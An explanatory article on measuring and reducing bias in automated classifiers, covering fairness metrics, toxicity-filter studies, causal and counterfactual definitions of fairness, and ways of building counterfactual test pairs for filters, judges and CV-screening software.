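# Counterfactual Testing and Training Objectives for Reducing Bias in Automated Classifiers

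## What a biased classifier is, and where classifiers serve as checkers

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. For example, it may label an email "spam" or "not spam", a loan application "approve" or "refuse", or an online comment "toxic" or "acceptable". A classifier is biased when its output depends on a sensitive attribute, meaning a group characteristic such as race, sex, religion or dialect that should not by itself change the output. Counterfactual testing is one way to find such bias. A tester changes the social group an input refers to and compares the classifier's output before and after. If the outputs differ without good reason, developers can change how they train the classifier to reduce the difference. Much of the early work on text dealt with filters for abusive comments, and the same methods now matter for programs that check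 the output of other AI systems.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most classifiers compute a number before they output a category. In logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds, every feature of the input has a numerical weight. A feature x₁ might be 1 if a comment contains the word "idiot" and 0 if it does not. The program adds up the weighted features and a constant b:

z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

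The total z is the raw score, or logit, and it can be any number. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns it into a probability between 0 and 1. Google's *Logistic regression* lists probabilities of 0.269 for a logit of −1, 0.5 for 0 and 0.881 for 2. The curve flattens towards both ends. Raising the logit from 0 to 1 adds 0.231 to the probability, but raising it from 5 to 6 adds only 0.004, so a bias can be large in the logit and still hardly show in the probability. Neural networks replace the weighted sum with a much longer computation, but a yes-or-no classifier usually still ends in a logit and a sigmoid.

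The operator picks a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* uses two emails with spam scores of 0.99 and 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The true positive rate is the share of real spam that the filter catches, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate email that it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold tends to lower both. The term "positive" can be confusing because it means whatever the classifier looks for, so a positive result is good for a job applicant but bad for someone whose comment a toxicity filter has flagged.

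The weights come from training. Developers collect examples with known labels and choose a loss, a number that grows as the predictions get worse. A common choice is −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gave the correct label. A toxic comment that scores 0.881 for toxicity then has a loss of 0.13, and one that scores 0.269 has a loss of 1.31. An optimisation procedure adjusts the weights step by step to lower the average loss. It can use any pattern that does this, whether or not a person would accept the pattern as a reason. For example, if a word turns up more often in toxic comments than elsewhere, putting a positive weight on it lowers the loss.

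### Comparing two groups

The oldest way to look for bias, called group fairness, is to compare a statistic between groups in real data. It has several versions, and a classifier can pass one and fail another. Suppose a classifier screens 100 job applicants from each of two groups, and someone later establishes who was qualified.

| | Qualified, shortlisted | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, shortlisted | Unqualified, rejected |
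|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 40 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
| Group B | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |

Demographic parity holds when the classifier gives the positive decision to the same share of each group. It fails here because 45 of 100 applicants in group A reach the shortlist, compared with 24 of 100 in group B.

Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed as an alternative, holds when the true positive rate and the false positive rate are both the same for every group. In symbols, with A for the group, Y for the true label and Ŷ for the decision:

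P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1, Y = y), for y = 0 and y = 1

The classifier in the same table passes this test. It shortlists 80% of qualified applicants in each group (40 of 50 in group A and 16 of 20 in group B). It wrongly shortlists 10% of unqualified applicants in each group (5 of 50 in group A and 8 of 80 in group B).

The two verdicts differ because half of group A is qualified and only a fifth of group B is. To reach demographic parity by shortlisting 45 people from group B, the employer would have to include at least 25 unqualified ones, raising the false positive rate there from 10% to 31%. Even a classifier that shortlisted exactly the qualified people would fail demographic parity, because it would choose 50 people from group A and 20 from group B. Hardt and colleagues objected to demographic parity partly for that reason. They also pointed out that an employer can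 satisfy it while choosing carefully from one group and carelessly from the other, as long as the totals match.

Equalized odds also has a weakness, because it assumes the labels are correct. If past assessors marked down members of group B, the "qualified" labels already contain their prejudice, and a classifier that copies it can pass. Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the guide to an open-source fairness toolkit, therefore recommends equalized odds where the historical data are sound and suggests demographic parity where the data are known to be biased. Someone has to judge the quality of the data before calculating either metric.

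Deleting the sensitive attribute from the input does not solve the problem. Hardt and colleagues call this "fairness through unawareness" and reject it, because other features usually predict the missing attribute well. For example, a CV that omits sex still includes a first name and may mention a women's sports team.

The same paper also proves a limit of its proposal. Both conditions use only the joint statistics of group, label and decision, and two situations with quite different causes can produce identical statistics, even if most people would call one fair and the other unfair. No test of this type can distinguish them. Unequal error rates are a warning, but they do not establish that the classifier responded to the attribute itself. Someone has to change the attribute and check whether the output changes to establish that.

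### How the problem first showed up in toxicity filters

Early versions of a comment classifier built by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced this to the training data, 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages that human raters had marked toxic or non-toxic. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in the team's test set were toxic. If the training data had the same mix, more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic, so a classifier that treated the word as a sign of toxicity would usually have been right on that data.

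An ordinary test set says little about this, so the team built an artificial one. They wrote sentence templates with a gap for an identity term, some harmless ("I am a … person, ask me anything") and some abusive ("I hate all …"), and filled the gap from a list of 51 terms, 50 of which appear in their charts. That gave 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Since the wording around the gap stays put, a difference in error rates between "gay" and "straight" has to come from the term. They summed the differences into one figure, where FPR is the false positive rate over the whole set and FPRₜ the rate for sentences with term t:

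False positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|

A matching measure covers false negatives. Both measures depend on the threshold, so the team added one that does not, called "pinned AUC." The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a random toxic comment scores higher than a random harmless one. It can miss bias when computed separately for each group. If every comment about short people scores too high, the toxic ones can still score higher than the harmless ones. The team therefore computed pinned AUC on comments about one group mixed with an equally large sample of all comments.

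To correct this, the team added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles containing the worst-affected terms, enough to bring the toxic share for each term back to the average at every comment length. They checked 1,000 such passages by hand and found 99.5% non-toxic. A control model got 4,620 random passages instead. The false positive difference fell from 74.13 to 52.94 with the targeted text but rose slightly, to 77.72, with the random text, so the improvement came from the choice of text rather than the extra volume. Overall accuracy barely changed, with AUC going from 0.960 to 0.959.

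The improvement was real but partial, since about 70% of the measured difference remained. The totals presumably add up the ten training runs that the team did for each version, because a sum over some 50 terms cannot exceed 50 for a single model. If so, the false positive rate for a typical term differed from the average by about 0.15 before the fix and about 0.11 after it.

*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), written by most of the same team, acknowledges that pinned AUC is unreliable when the share of toxic comments varies between groups, as it does in practice. It replaces pinned AUC with several separate measures. One measures how often harmless comments about a group score lower than toxic comments about anything else. The team also released nearly two million real comments with human labels, 450,000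 of them annotated for the identities they mention, which reduced the dependence on templates.

Real comments showed the same pattern. Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti (2019), in *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*, trained several small classifiers on comments from Civil Comments, a defunct commenting platform. Comments that mentioned an identity were toxic 14.9% of the time, against 6.8% for the rest. The classifiers' false positive rates, the share of harmless comments wrongly flagged as toxic, were two to three times higher for comments that mentioned an identity. The researchers then rebalanced the training data, which raised logistic regression's false positive rate from 3% to 10% for those comments and from 1% to 6% for the rest. Whether that counts as progress depends on the statistic, because the ratio between the two rates shrank from 3 to about 1.7 while the gap doubled from two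 percentage points to four.

### Classifiers that decide and classifiers that check

Dixon and colleagues distinguished a model's bias from the unfairness of its use. Suppose a filter scores any comment containing the word "gay" too high. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, the bias makes it harder to discuss gay people there. If moderators instead review all comments before publication, starting with the high-scoring ones, those comments may appear sooner than others. The damage therefore depends on how the output is used, and classifiers have two broad uses.

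Some classifiers are used to make decisions about people, such as ranking job applicants or predicting who will repay a loan. Each error affects an identifiable person, who may notice it and complain.

Other classifiers check the output of another system. Toxicity filters score text for abuse. Safety filters such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma screen a language model's inputs and outputs using a written policy that the operator supplies. A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares outputs, and a reward model is a model whose scores steer the training of another model. When people use any of these to judge whether a system's text or decisions are biased, toxic or unsafe, it acts as an automated fairness checker. A checker's error may never reach a person who could object to it, and it goes into a dataset or benchmark score and from there into the next model.

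Jigsaw's public filter, Perspective API, is the best-documented case, partly because its planned closure at the end of 2026 has led researchers to review how it was used. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study it. In 29 of them, researchers used it to remove text from language models' training data, and in 61 they used it to evaluate such models, mostly by labelling their outputs. Perspective flags African-American English, reclaimed slurs and LGBTQ content too often. Filtering a training corpus with it therefore removes a disproportionate amount of this writing, and the resulting model handles it worse. Scoring the model with Perspective afterwards does not reveal the problem, because the scores contain the same errors. Other researchers used its scores as training labels, and classifiers that had copied its mistakes then did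 well on benchmarks that Perspective had labelled. The mechanism behind this loop is hard to dispute, but Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their case for it rests on the literature and qualitative evidence, and nobody has yet measured how much bias it adds.

Reward models pass bias on more directly, because training pushes a language model towards whatever they score highly. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, found that reward models match the opinions of several demographic groups poorly and can systematically reward harmful stereotypes. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) used a cleaner test, keeping a response word for word and swapping only the demographic attribute in the prompt. A reward model gave the same response a higher score for the white or male version of the prompt.

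A flat bonus like that may do little harm by itself, because GRPO, the study's training method, compares responses to the same prompt, and a bonus they all share cancels out. But the reward model also gave higher scores to content tailored to whichever version of the prompt it was scoring. Those score differences do not cancel out, and they reward the language model for answering the two groups differently.

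Anyone who relies on a checker therefore needs to find its bias pathways, the routes by which a sensitive attribute affects the output, and reduce them in training. A pathway can be a group word, a name, a dialect or a topic associated with a group. It can be found by changing inputs and comparing the outputs. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard example of toxicity classifiers that rated "Some people are gay" toxic and "Some people are straight" non-toxic. These sentences form a counterfactual pair, two inputs that differ only in the sensitive attribute and what is meant to change with it. Such pairs are a practical substitute for a stricter, causal definition of counterfactual fairness.

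Developers can reduce the bias by changing the training data, as Jigsaw did, or by changing the loss. Counterfactual logit pairing, for instance, adds a penalty to the prediction error that grows with the difference between the two sentences' raw scores. This trains the classifier to keep that difference small as well as predict the correct labels.

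## Deciding which differences count as bias

If replacing "gay" with "straight" changes a filter's score, the filter is responding to the word, but that response isn't necessarily wrong. A tester has to decide whether it is before building any test pairs. The answer depends on how the group affects the output, and people disagree about which kinds of influence are acceptable.

Graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s are the standard example. The university admitted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020, *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*). The gap disappeared within individual departments. It arose because women applied more often to departments with many applicants per place. Almost anyone would call it discrimination if admissions staff had marked women down for being women, but a gap that comes from the choice of department is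 harder to judge. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider it acceptable if the choice is under the applicant's control. Someone who thinks schools steer girls away from mathematics could accept the same figures and still call the result unfair.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a definition of fairness that compares a person with the same person in a different group. The definition relies on a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify how each variable gets its value. Some variables are observable, such as race or an exam result. Others are background factors, written U, which influence the observable variables but have no causes inside the model. People usually draw the model as a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. To intervene on a variable, the modeller deletes its equation, fixes its value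 and leaves the other equations unchanged.

Let A be the sensitive attribute, X the person's other observed features and Ŷ the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome y and every alternative value a′ of the attribute,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

The left side is the probability of outcome y for the person as they are. The right side is the probability for the same person if their attribute had been a′. Features that the attribute influences may change along with it, and everything else stays the same. The calculation has three steps:

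1. Infer the person's background factors from what is known about them.
2. Change the attribute to a′.
3. Recompute the other variables, and then the prediction, from the equations.

One of the paper's examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than others do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. Suppose a driver's liking for red is X = A + U, where A is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, and U is aggressiveness. Let the accident risk be 2U. A member of the group with X = 3 must have U = 2. Changing A to 0 while keeping U at 2 gives X = 2. A premium that rises with X alone is therefore unfair, because it would have been lower if the same driver had belonged to another group. A premium of 2(X − A) is 4 in both cases and matches the real risk. To be fair, the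 insurer has to use race to subtract the part of the colour preference that comes from it.

This approach works only if the causal model's equations are right, and nobody can fully check them. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even when the data include experiments on every variable. They describe the untestable parts of a causal model as conjectures that new evidence may overturn.

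"Counterfactual Fairness" (Kusner et al., 2017) tests its method on a survey of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. The researchers believed that race and sex had affected all of these scores, so they could not use any of them directly. One version of their predictor inferred a hidden "knowledge" factor for each student, and another used only the part of each score that race and sex did not predict. The typical prediction error was 0.929 for the first version and 0.918 for the second, which is 5 to 6% higher than the 0.873 for a model that used all the scores along with race and sex. Dropping race and sex from that model gave an error of 0.894, but by the researchers' own test it still treated people differently by race. That test assumed their causal model was true, so the experiment is better evidence of how much accuracy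 the method loses than of how fair it is.

### Direct, mediated and spurious effects

Kusner and colleagues' main definition counts every effect of the attribute as unacceptable, including an effect through the choice of department. Anyone who wants to permit some effects and forbid others has to separate the routes. Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, distinguish three:

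- A direct effect goes straight from the attribute to the output (A → Y).
- A mediated effect, which they call indirect, passes through something the attribute influences (A → W → Y).
- A spurious effect comes from a common cause of the attribute and the output (A ← Z → Y), so changing the attribute would not change the output.

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the spurious case with an imagined company that hires only highly educated people. Education makes people in this society less religious, so believers and non-believers are hired at very different rates. A rejected applicant sues, and the court's expert runs six established measures of discrimination. All six are zero because they capture only the effects of religion, while the whole gap comes from education. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore define a separate measure for each of the three routes. The court still has to decide whether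 to accept the company's defence that education matters for the job.

The same division applies to text. Suppose a toxicity filter gives a comment a logit of −1. If the writer belonged to a certain group, the comment would also contain a word naming the group, which adds 0.6 to the logit, and two markers of the group's dialect, which add 0.4 each. Here the group word counts as the attribute itself, and the dialect markers count as mediators.

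| Signals of the group in the comment | Logit | Probability of "toxic" |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0.269 |
| Group word only | −0.4 | 0.401 |
| Two dialect markers only | −0.2 | 0.450 |
| Group word and both markers | 0.4 | 0.599 |

In the logit, the direct effect is 0.6, the mediated effect is 0.8 and the total is 1.4. Deleting the group word leaves the mediated effect, which is more than half of the total. With a threshold of 0.5, the deletion still moves the comment from "toxic" back to "acceptable", so a developer who looked only at decisions might think the problem had gone. In the probability, the direct effect is 0.132, the mediated effect is 0.181 and the total is 0.330, so the two effects do not add up to the total.

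A spurious effect can also widen the average gap between the groups. Suppose the region where people grow up influences both which group they belong to and whether they write about football, and football vocabulary adds 0.5 to the logit. If 60% of the group's comments and 20% of other people's are about football, the average gap rises by 0.2, to 1.6. Changing a comment's group word and dialect would not reveal that extra 0.2.

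*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) uses this separation of routes to define a fair decision as one that would have been the same had the attribute been different along the unfair routes only. In a linear model, the effect along one route is the product of the effects on its arrows, and the total effect along several routes is the sum of their individual effects. In the filter example, the dialect route contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8.

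For more complicated models, *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes a two-pass calculation. The first pass computes every variable with the attribute at its original value. The second pass sets the attribute to its new value and recomputes each variable, using new values for causes that lie on the chosen routes and first-pass values for all other causes. Choosing only the dialect route changes the logit from −1 to −0.2, as shown in the third row of the table.

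Chiappa and Gillam also show how to remove an unfair effect without discarding the variable that carries it. Suppose the dialect route is unfair and a writer uses three markers, two of which the model attributes to group membership. The corrected input keeps only the third. Deleting all three would also remove the marker particular to that writer, which may help the prediction.

### Who decides which routes are acceptable

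Causal models do not settle which routes are unfair, but the law offers one starting point. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) connects the routes to two American legal doctrines. Disparate treatment means using the protected attribute itself to decide, and Plečko and Bareinboim read the doctrine as a ban on the direct effect. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice harms one group more than another. An employer can defend such a practice as a "business necessity" if it is relevant to the job, and in causal terms that defence is a list of permitted routes. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, also covers decisions in which race or sex was one motivating factor among several, so they consider the direct effect at best an incomplete version of what the law prohibits.

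Anyone who compares group averages must still choose which differences count as bias. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that training a classifier until two groups receive equal average decisions is almost never enough to keep the effects along the separate routes small, because those effects can cancel. If members of the group in the filter example also tended to write about topics that lowered the logit by 1.4, the average gap would vanish, but the group word would still add 0.6 to the logit of every comment that contained it.

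The list of permitted routes also affects which statistics are equal across groups. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) describes an experiment that repeatedly removed the effects of all forbidden routes from a dataset, changing the list each time. With no permitted routes, the results were closest to demographic parity and furthest from predictive parity, which holds when people who get the same prediction have the same rate of actual outcomes in both groups. Permitting some routes gave results in between. When two teams disagree about which statistic to equalise, the underlying disagreement may therefore be about which routes are legitimate.

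### Pairs that deserve different outputs

In text, the group word sometimes changes what a sentence means. Garg and colleagues compare "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". People often use the first as an insult and rarely use the second that way, so a toxicity filter should score them differently. They form an asymmetric pair, meaning a counterfactual pair whose members should get different outputs. "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" are symmetric, because both are harmless statements of fact. The same two words change in both pairs, so a tester cannot identify asymmetric pairs from a list of words and has to consider the whole sentence and how people use it. A developer who trains a filter to score all pairs equally may cause it to miss insults aimed at a vulnerable group.

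Garg and colleagues argue that asymmetric pairs should be rarer when the original comment is harmless, since most ways of swapping the group in a harmless comment leave it harmless. But if a comment is toxic only because it attacks a particular group, swapping the group can remove the attack. They therefore measured non-toxic comments separately and concentrated on those. This shortcut is sensible for a large dataset, but it doesn't exclude every asymmetric pair. For example, "That's so straight" is harmless, but replacing "straight" with "gay" turns it into an insult.

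Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue more broadly for treating groups differently when the facts differ. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 treated any difference between groups as a fault, so a model that ignored groups completely could get full marks. They then wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions, half with a right answer that distinguishes between the groups and half with one that treats them alike.

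Some questions in Wang and colleagues' benchmark are descriptive, with answers that depend on facts or law. For example, if a clothing shop bans its staff from wearing anything on their heads, which can it refuse to let a job applicant wear, a baseball cap or a hijab? The right answer is the cap, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. Other questions are normative and depend on values. For example, Wang and colleagues treat a false assumption as more harmful when it matches a stereotype, so assuming that a Muslim is a terrorist counts as worse than assuming it of an atheist. They accept that people may reject their normative answers and advise users to pick the parts of the benchmark that fit their purpose.

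Each model receives two scores. Difference awareness is the share of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group. Contextual awareness is the number of those correct answers divided by the sum of that number and the number of questions on which the model singled out a group when it should not have. A model that picked the right group on all 1,000 questions calling for a distinction, but also singled out a group on all 1,000 of the others, would score 1 on difference awareness and 0.5 on contextual awareness.

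In tests of ten models in late 2024, Gemma-2 9b and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on older fairness benchmarks but seldom reached 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Prompts telling three of the larger models to avoid bias nearly always lowered difference awareness. After such a prompt, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would reply that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged the models to notice differences raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness. These models are old now, but the result is a reason for caution about the usual remedy, because a general instruction to be unbiased doesn't specify when a difference is justified.

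Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, suggest another explanation for the low scores. A model may recognise the relevant difference but default to equal treatment because it is hard to identify the difference and work out its consequences at the same time. They propose having the model first identify which group differences matter, then decide. If they are right, a better procedure may improve a language-model judge more than better knowledge would.

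### Whether anyone can change race or sex alone

All of these definitions assume that it makes sense to change someone's race or sex and ask what would follow. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that it often does not. They dispute modularity, the assumption that a modeller can change one arrow in a causal diagram without changing the other arrows or the meaning of any variable.

Religion is the first example. A causal diagram might show "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and believing that the Pope is infallible. Under modularity, a modeller could send all Catholics to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, delete their belief in the resurrection, and still treat "Catholic" as the same variable with the same remaining effects. But those practices and beliefs are part of what Catholicism is. An individual Catholic can skip Mass, but changing the practices across a whole society changes the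 category.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the same argument about sex. The fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments, and that people associate mathematics with men, is part of the social meaning of being male or female, not a separate consequence of a bodily trait. For comparison, they imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The decision is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not discrimination in the sense that sex discrimination is, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society began to steer people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would become discriminatory because of that wider pattern. On this view, separating the "direct" effect of sex from its "effects" through department choice removes what makes the treatment wrong.

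Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion from theories of race. Some philosophers deny that races exist, which leaves nothing to change. Others hold that history and power relations created racial categories, which makes it hard to make sense of changing one person's race while leaving that history in place. The procedure fits easily only with the view that race is a biological trait, which Kasirzadeh and Smart consider scientifically outdated. They also ask which imagined world a tester should use to judge a claim such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." A Nora who was not Latina might have grown up in a different place and attended a different school, so whether the claim is true may depend on how many of these circumstances the tester changes along with her ethnicity.

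Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness allows a person's other features to change if the protected attribute influences them. Kasirzadeh and Smart are therefore not entirely fair when they describe it as holding all those features fixed. They have a better point when they ask how anyone knows what the attribute influences, since the whole calculation depends on that.

Kusner and colleagues had already replied that changing "race" can be shorthand for many smaller changes, some of which people can make. For example, replacing the names on job applications can change the race an employer perceives. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this too, arguing that there is no agreement about what people perceive when they perceive race.

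The answer is simpler for text classifiers. Garg and colleagues note that they change identity words in a comment, not anyone's identity. A tester can run a filter on "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" and compare the scores. This doesn't require imagining a different society, and the result is a fact about the filter whichever account of race or sex is correct. This answer seems right, and it is enough to justify the tests.

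Anyone who gives this reply concedes a good deal, though. A word swap measures how a classifier responds to a word, which reveals little about how it treats a group of people, who also differ in dialect, subject matter and much else that the swap doesn't change. A filter could pass every swap of group words and still flag one group's writing far more often. Choosing the signals also brings back the question the reply was meant to avoid, because deciding which names or phrases stand for a group requires a view of what the group is. The objection also affects how to interpret the filter example, although the split between 0.6 and 0.8 is correct arithmetic whichever theory of race is true. If a dialect is part of what belonging to the group means, a developer has no reason to treat the 0.8 as a lesser form of bias merely because it is "mediated".

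### Writing the rule down before testing

To apply this, a tester can write one sentence for each signal the test will change: "In this task, changing this signal may (or may not) change the output, because …" The default is "may not". To write "may", the tester needs a reason that bears on the question the classifier is supposed to answer. A toxicity filter is supposed to judge whether a comment is abusive, so the tester could write "may" because people use a phrase as an insult, but not because a word is common in toxic comments.

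Following Wang and colleagues, the tester should also mark each reason as factual or value-based, since evidence can correct a factual reason but only the people responsible for the system can settle a disagreement about values. Kasirzadeh and Smart would also have the tester record what he or she takes the group to be and whom he or she consulted about it.

A rule that permits a difference between groups should specify its direction and, where possible, its size. For predictions of real outcomes, *Mind the Gap* (2024) offers the standard that the attribute's effect on the score should equal its effect on the outcome, even when that effect runs through a factor that business necessity permits. If a permitted factor makes one group 3 percentage points more likely to default on loans, it can justify a 3-point difference in predicted risk but not a 10-point one.

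The entries for several tasks might look like this:

| Task | Signal changed | May the output change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity filter | Group word in a neutral statement ("Some people are …") | No | Neither version is abusive |
| Toxicity filter | Group word in "That's so …" | Yes, higher for "gay" | Fact: people use one version as an insult |
| Toxicity filter | Dialect, with the same meaning | No | Dialect does not make a comment abusive |
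| Toxicity filter | Speaker's group, in a comment with a reclaimed slur | Undecided | Value: people disagree about who may use the word |
| CV screening | Applicant's first name | No | A name is not a qualification |
| Judge of legal answers | Baseball cap or hijab, under a shop's ban on headwear | Yes | Fact: the law protects religious practice |

The tester should keep undecided pairs out of the main score and report them separately, so that nobody can hide a bad result by calling the pair asymmetric. The team should also finish the table before anyone sees the classifier's scores, because a developer who has already found a large gap has a motive to justify it.

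## Building counterfactual pairs and measuring the difference

After writing down the rule, the tester needs counterfactual pairs to apply it to. These are harder to make from real sentences than from simple ones like "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight". Real sentences often refer to a group in several places, and changing those references tends to change something else too, such as the grammar, the topic or the apparent quality of a CV. The classifier may then respond to the accidental change, and the tester will record that response as bias.

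### Word lists and templates

The easiest method needs only a list of group words. A program can insert these words into templates, as Dixon and colleagues did with Jigsaw's toxicity filter, or find them in real text and replace each with a counterpart. Templates give the tester the most control and can produce thousands of pairs with almost no effort. But few people write comments that look like templates, so a filter that does well on templates can still do badly on real comments.

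Swapping words in real text avoids that problem but can introduce grammatical errors. "Her" sometimes becomes "his" and sometimes "him", and the program has to work out which. *Perturbation Augmentation for Fairer NLP* (Qian, Ross and colleagues, 2022) compares how two rule-based tools handled a sentence beginning "she bent over to kiss her friends cheek". AugLy wrote "he bent over to kiss him friends cheek", and TextFlint changed nothing. Ambiguous words are also hard to swap. "Black" and "white" often name colours, so some developers leave them off their lists, and their tests then miss two of the most common words for race.

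A list also contains only the references its author thought of. Suppose a commenter argues that headscarves are a cultural choice, since some Muslim women don't wear them. Replacing "Muslim" with "Jewish" leaves the word "headscarves" unchanged, so the comment still seems to be about Islam.

### Rewriting with a language model

Qian and colleagues paid 524 crowdworkers to rewrite text over five months. Each worker received a passage, a word in it that referred to a group, and a new group. The worker then changed the word and everything else that depended on it. The resulting dataset, PANDA, has 98,583 pairs. About 70% change gender, roughly 15% change race, and roughly 15% change age.

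Qian and colleagues then trained a model on these pairs to do the same rewriting. It turned a passage about Queen Victoria into one about King Victor, with the right title and pronouns throughout. On average, its rewrites were 5.2 word edits away from the human versions, compared with 7.9 for AugLy and 9.3 for TextFlint. The comparison favours the trained model because it learned from the same workers who wrote those human versions, but the model did avoid the pronoun errors. The team deliberately left words such as "surgeon" and "pink" alone because only statistics or stereotypes connect them with one sex, so their pairs test group words and names but not correlated topics.

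A general language model can rewrite text without any such training. In *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing*, Fryer, Axelrod and colleagues (2022) gave Google's LaMDA model real comments from the Civil Comments dataset that almost no annotator had considered toxic, with instructions such as "make this not about Muslims". LaMDA produced up to 16 versions of each comment, and an automatic filter picked the best. In the headscarf comment, LaMDA changed the headscarves to yarmulkes and the Muslim woman to a Jewish man.

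The researchers compared this method with three others on 200 comments about Islam. The first deleted every word on a list, the second replaced each listed word with a Christian equivalent, and the third used Polyjuice, an earlier program for generating counterfactual text. Three of the authors rated the results without knowing which method had produced them. A rewrite passed if it was fluent, no longer referred to Islam, deserved the same toxicity label and stayed reasonably close to the original meaning.

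| Method | Rewrites rated | Fluent | No reference to Islam | Passed on all four criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 200 | 46.6% | 87.6% | 33.0% |
| Word substitution | 200 | 96.5% | 88.7% | 84.5% |
| Polyjuice | 162 | 71.2% | 15.4% | 10.5% |
| LaMDA | 191 | 95.7% | 71.1% | 62.3% |

Simple substitution did clearly better on comments about Islam, but the topic suits it because most Islamic terms have an obvious Christian counterpart. On comments about Jewish, transgender, and gay or bisexual people, the two methods were about equal, with pass rates between 35% and 51%, although the researchers tried substitution on only 20 comments per topic. Writers seldom name majority groups, so a substituted phrase such as "cisgender athletes" still brings transgender people to mind. Much of LaMDA's trouble came from the automatic filter. In 105 of the 200 cases where the chosen rewrite failed,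 one of the researchers found a plausible version further down the list. Today's models write far better than LaMDA did, so these pass rates matter less now than the types of error.

The measured bias also depended on the method. Among rewrites that passed, substitution lowered Perspective API's toxicity score by 0.08 on average, LaMDA's rewrites by 0.15, and deletion by 0.17. Fryer and colleagues suspect that Perspective scores all mentions of religion as similarly toxic. If so, swapping one religion for another misses most of the bias, and a tester should also compare the original with a version that mentions no group.

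Their averages are weak evidence for this, though, because each covers a different set of comments. Only about 66 deletions passed, compared with 169 substitutions. LaMDA also sometimes changed the subject. In one comment it replaced the Muslim Brotherhood, Saudi Arabia and Qatar with the Democrats, the Republicans and the Supreme Court, and a change in score after an edit like that may have little to do with religion.

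### CVs in two phases

With CVs, a tester can write both members of the pair and settle the qualifications first. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) does this for software that ranks applicants. In the first phase, a language model writes CVs with no name, age, nationality, religion or disability. Some clearly match the job and others clearly don't. In the second phase, the model adds identity signals to each finished CV and is told to leave the skills and experience unchanged, because if it wrote a man's CV and a woman's CV separately, it might give them different careers. Including unsuitable candidates can reveal whether the software promotes unqualified members of a favoured group, which a test using only good CVs would miss.

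The example run used five jobs, 100 base CVs for each job and nine variants of every CV. Changing one attribute at a time is a sound idea, but none of the nine variants does this. One describes an older woman with a disability, while the baseline counts as a young man without one, so a difference in score can't be traced to age, gender or disability alone. Most variants also add a language, English or Arabic, which many employers would regard as a qualification.

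The researchers propose checking for accidental changes in quality by measuring whether the variant's similarity to the job description has changed. However, the ranking software uses the same similarity score to rank candidates, so the check cannot distinguish a CV that has become worse from software that is biased against it.

### When the pair differs in more than the group

Even a fluent rewrite can change what the text asks for. In *Meta-Fair*, Romero-Arjona, Parejo and colleagues (2025) had a language model write pairs of questions and later reviewed 670 tests that had indicated bias. In 57 of them, the questions were at fault. For example, adding "from a Taoist perspective" to a request for personal development tips changes the request, so a good answer should change too. Names also caused problems, because some models took "Krishna" or "Moses" to mean the religious figure rather than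 an ordinary person with that name.

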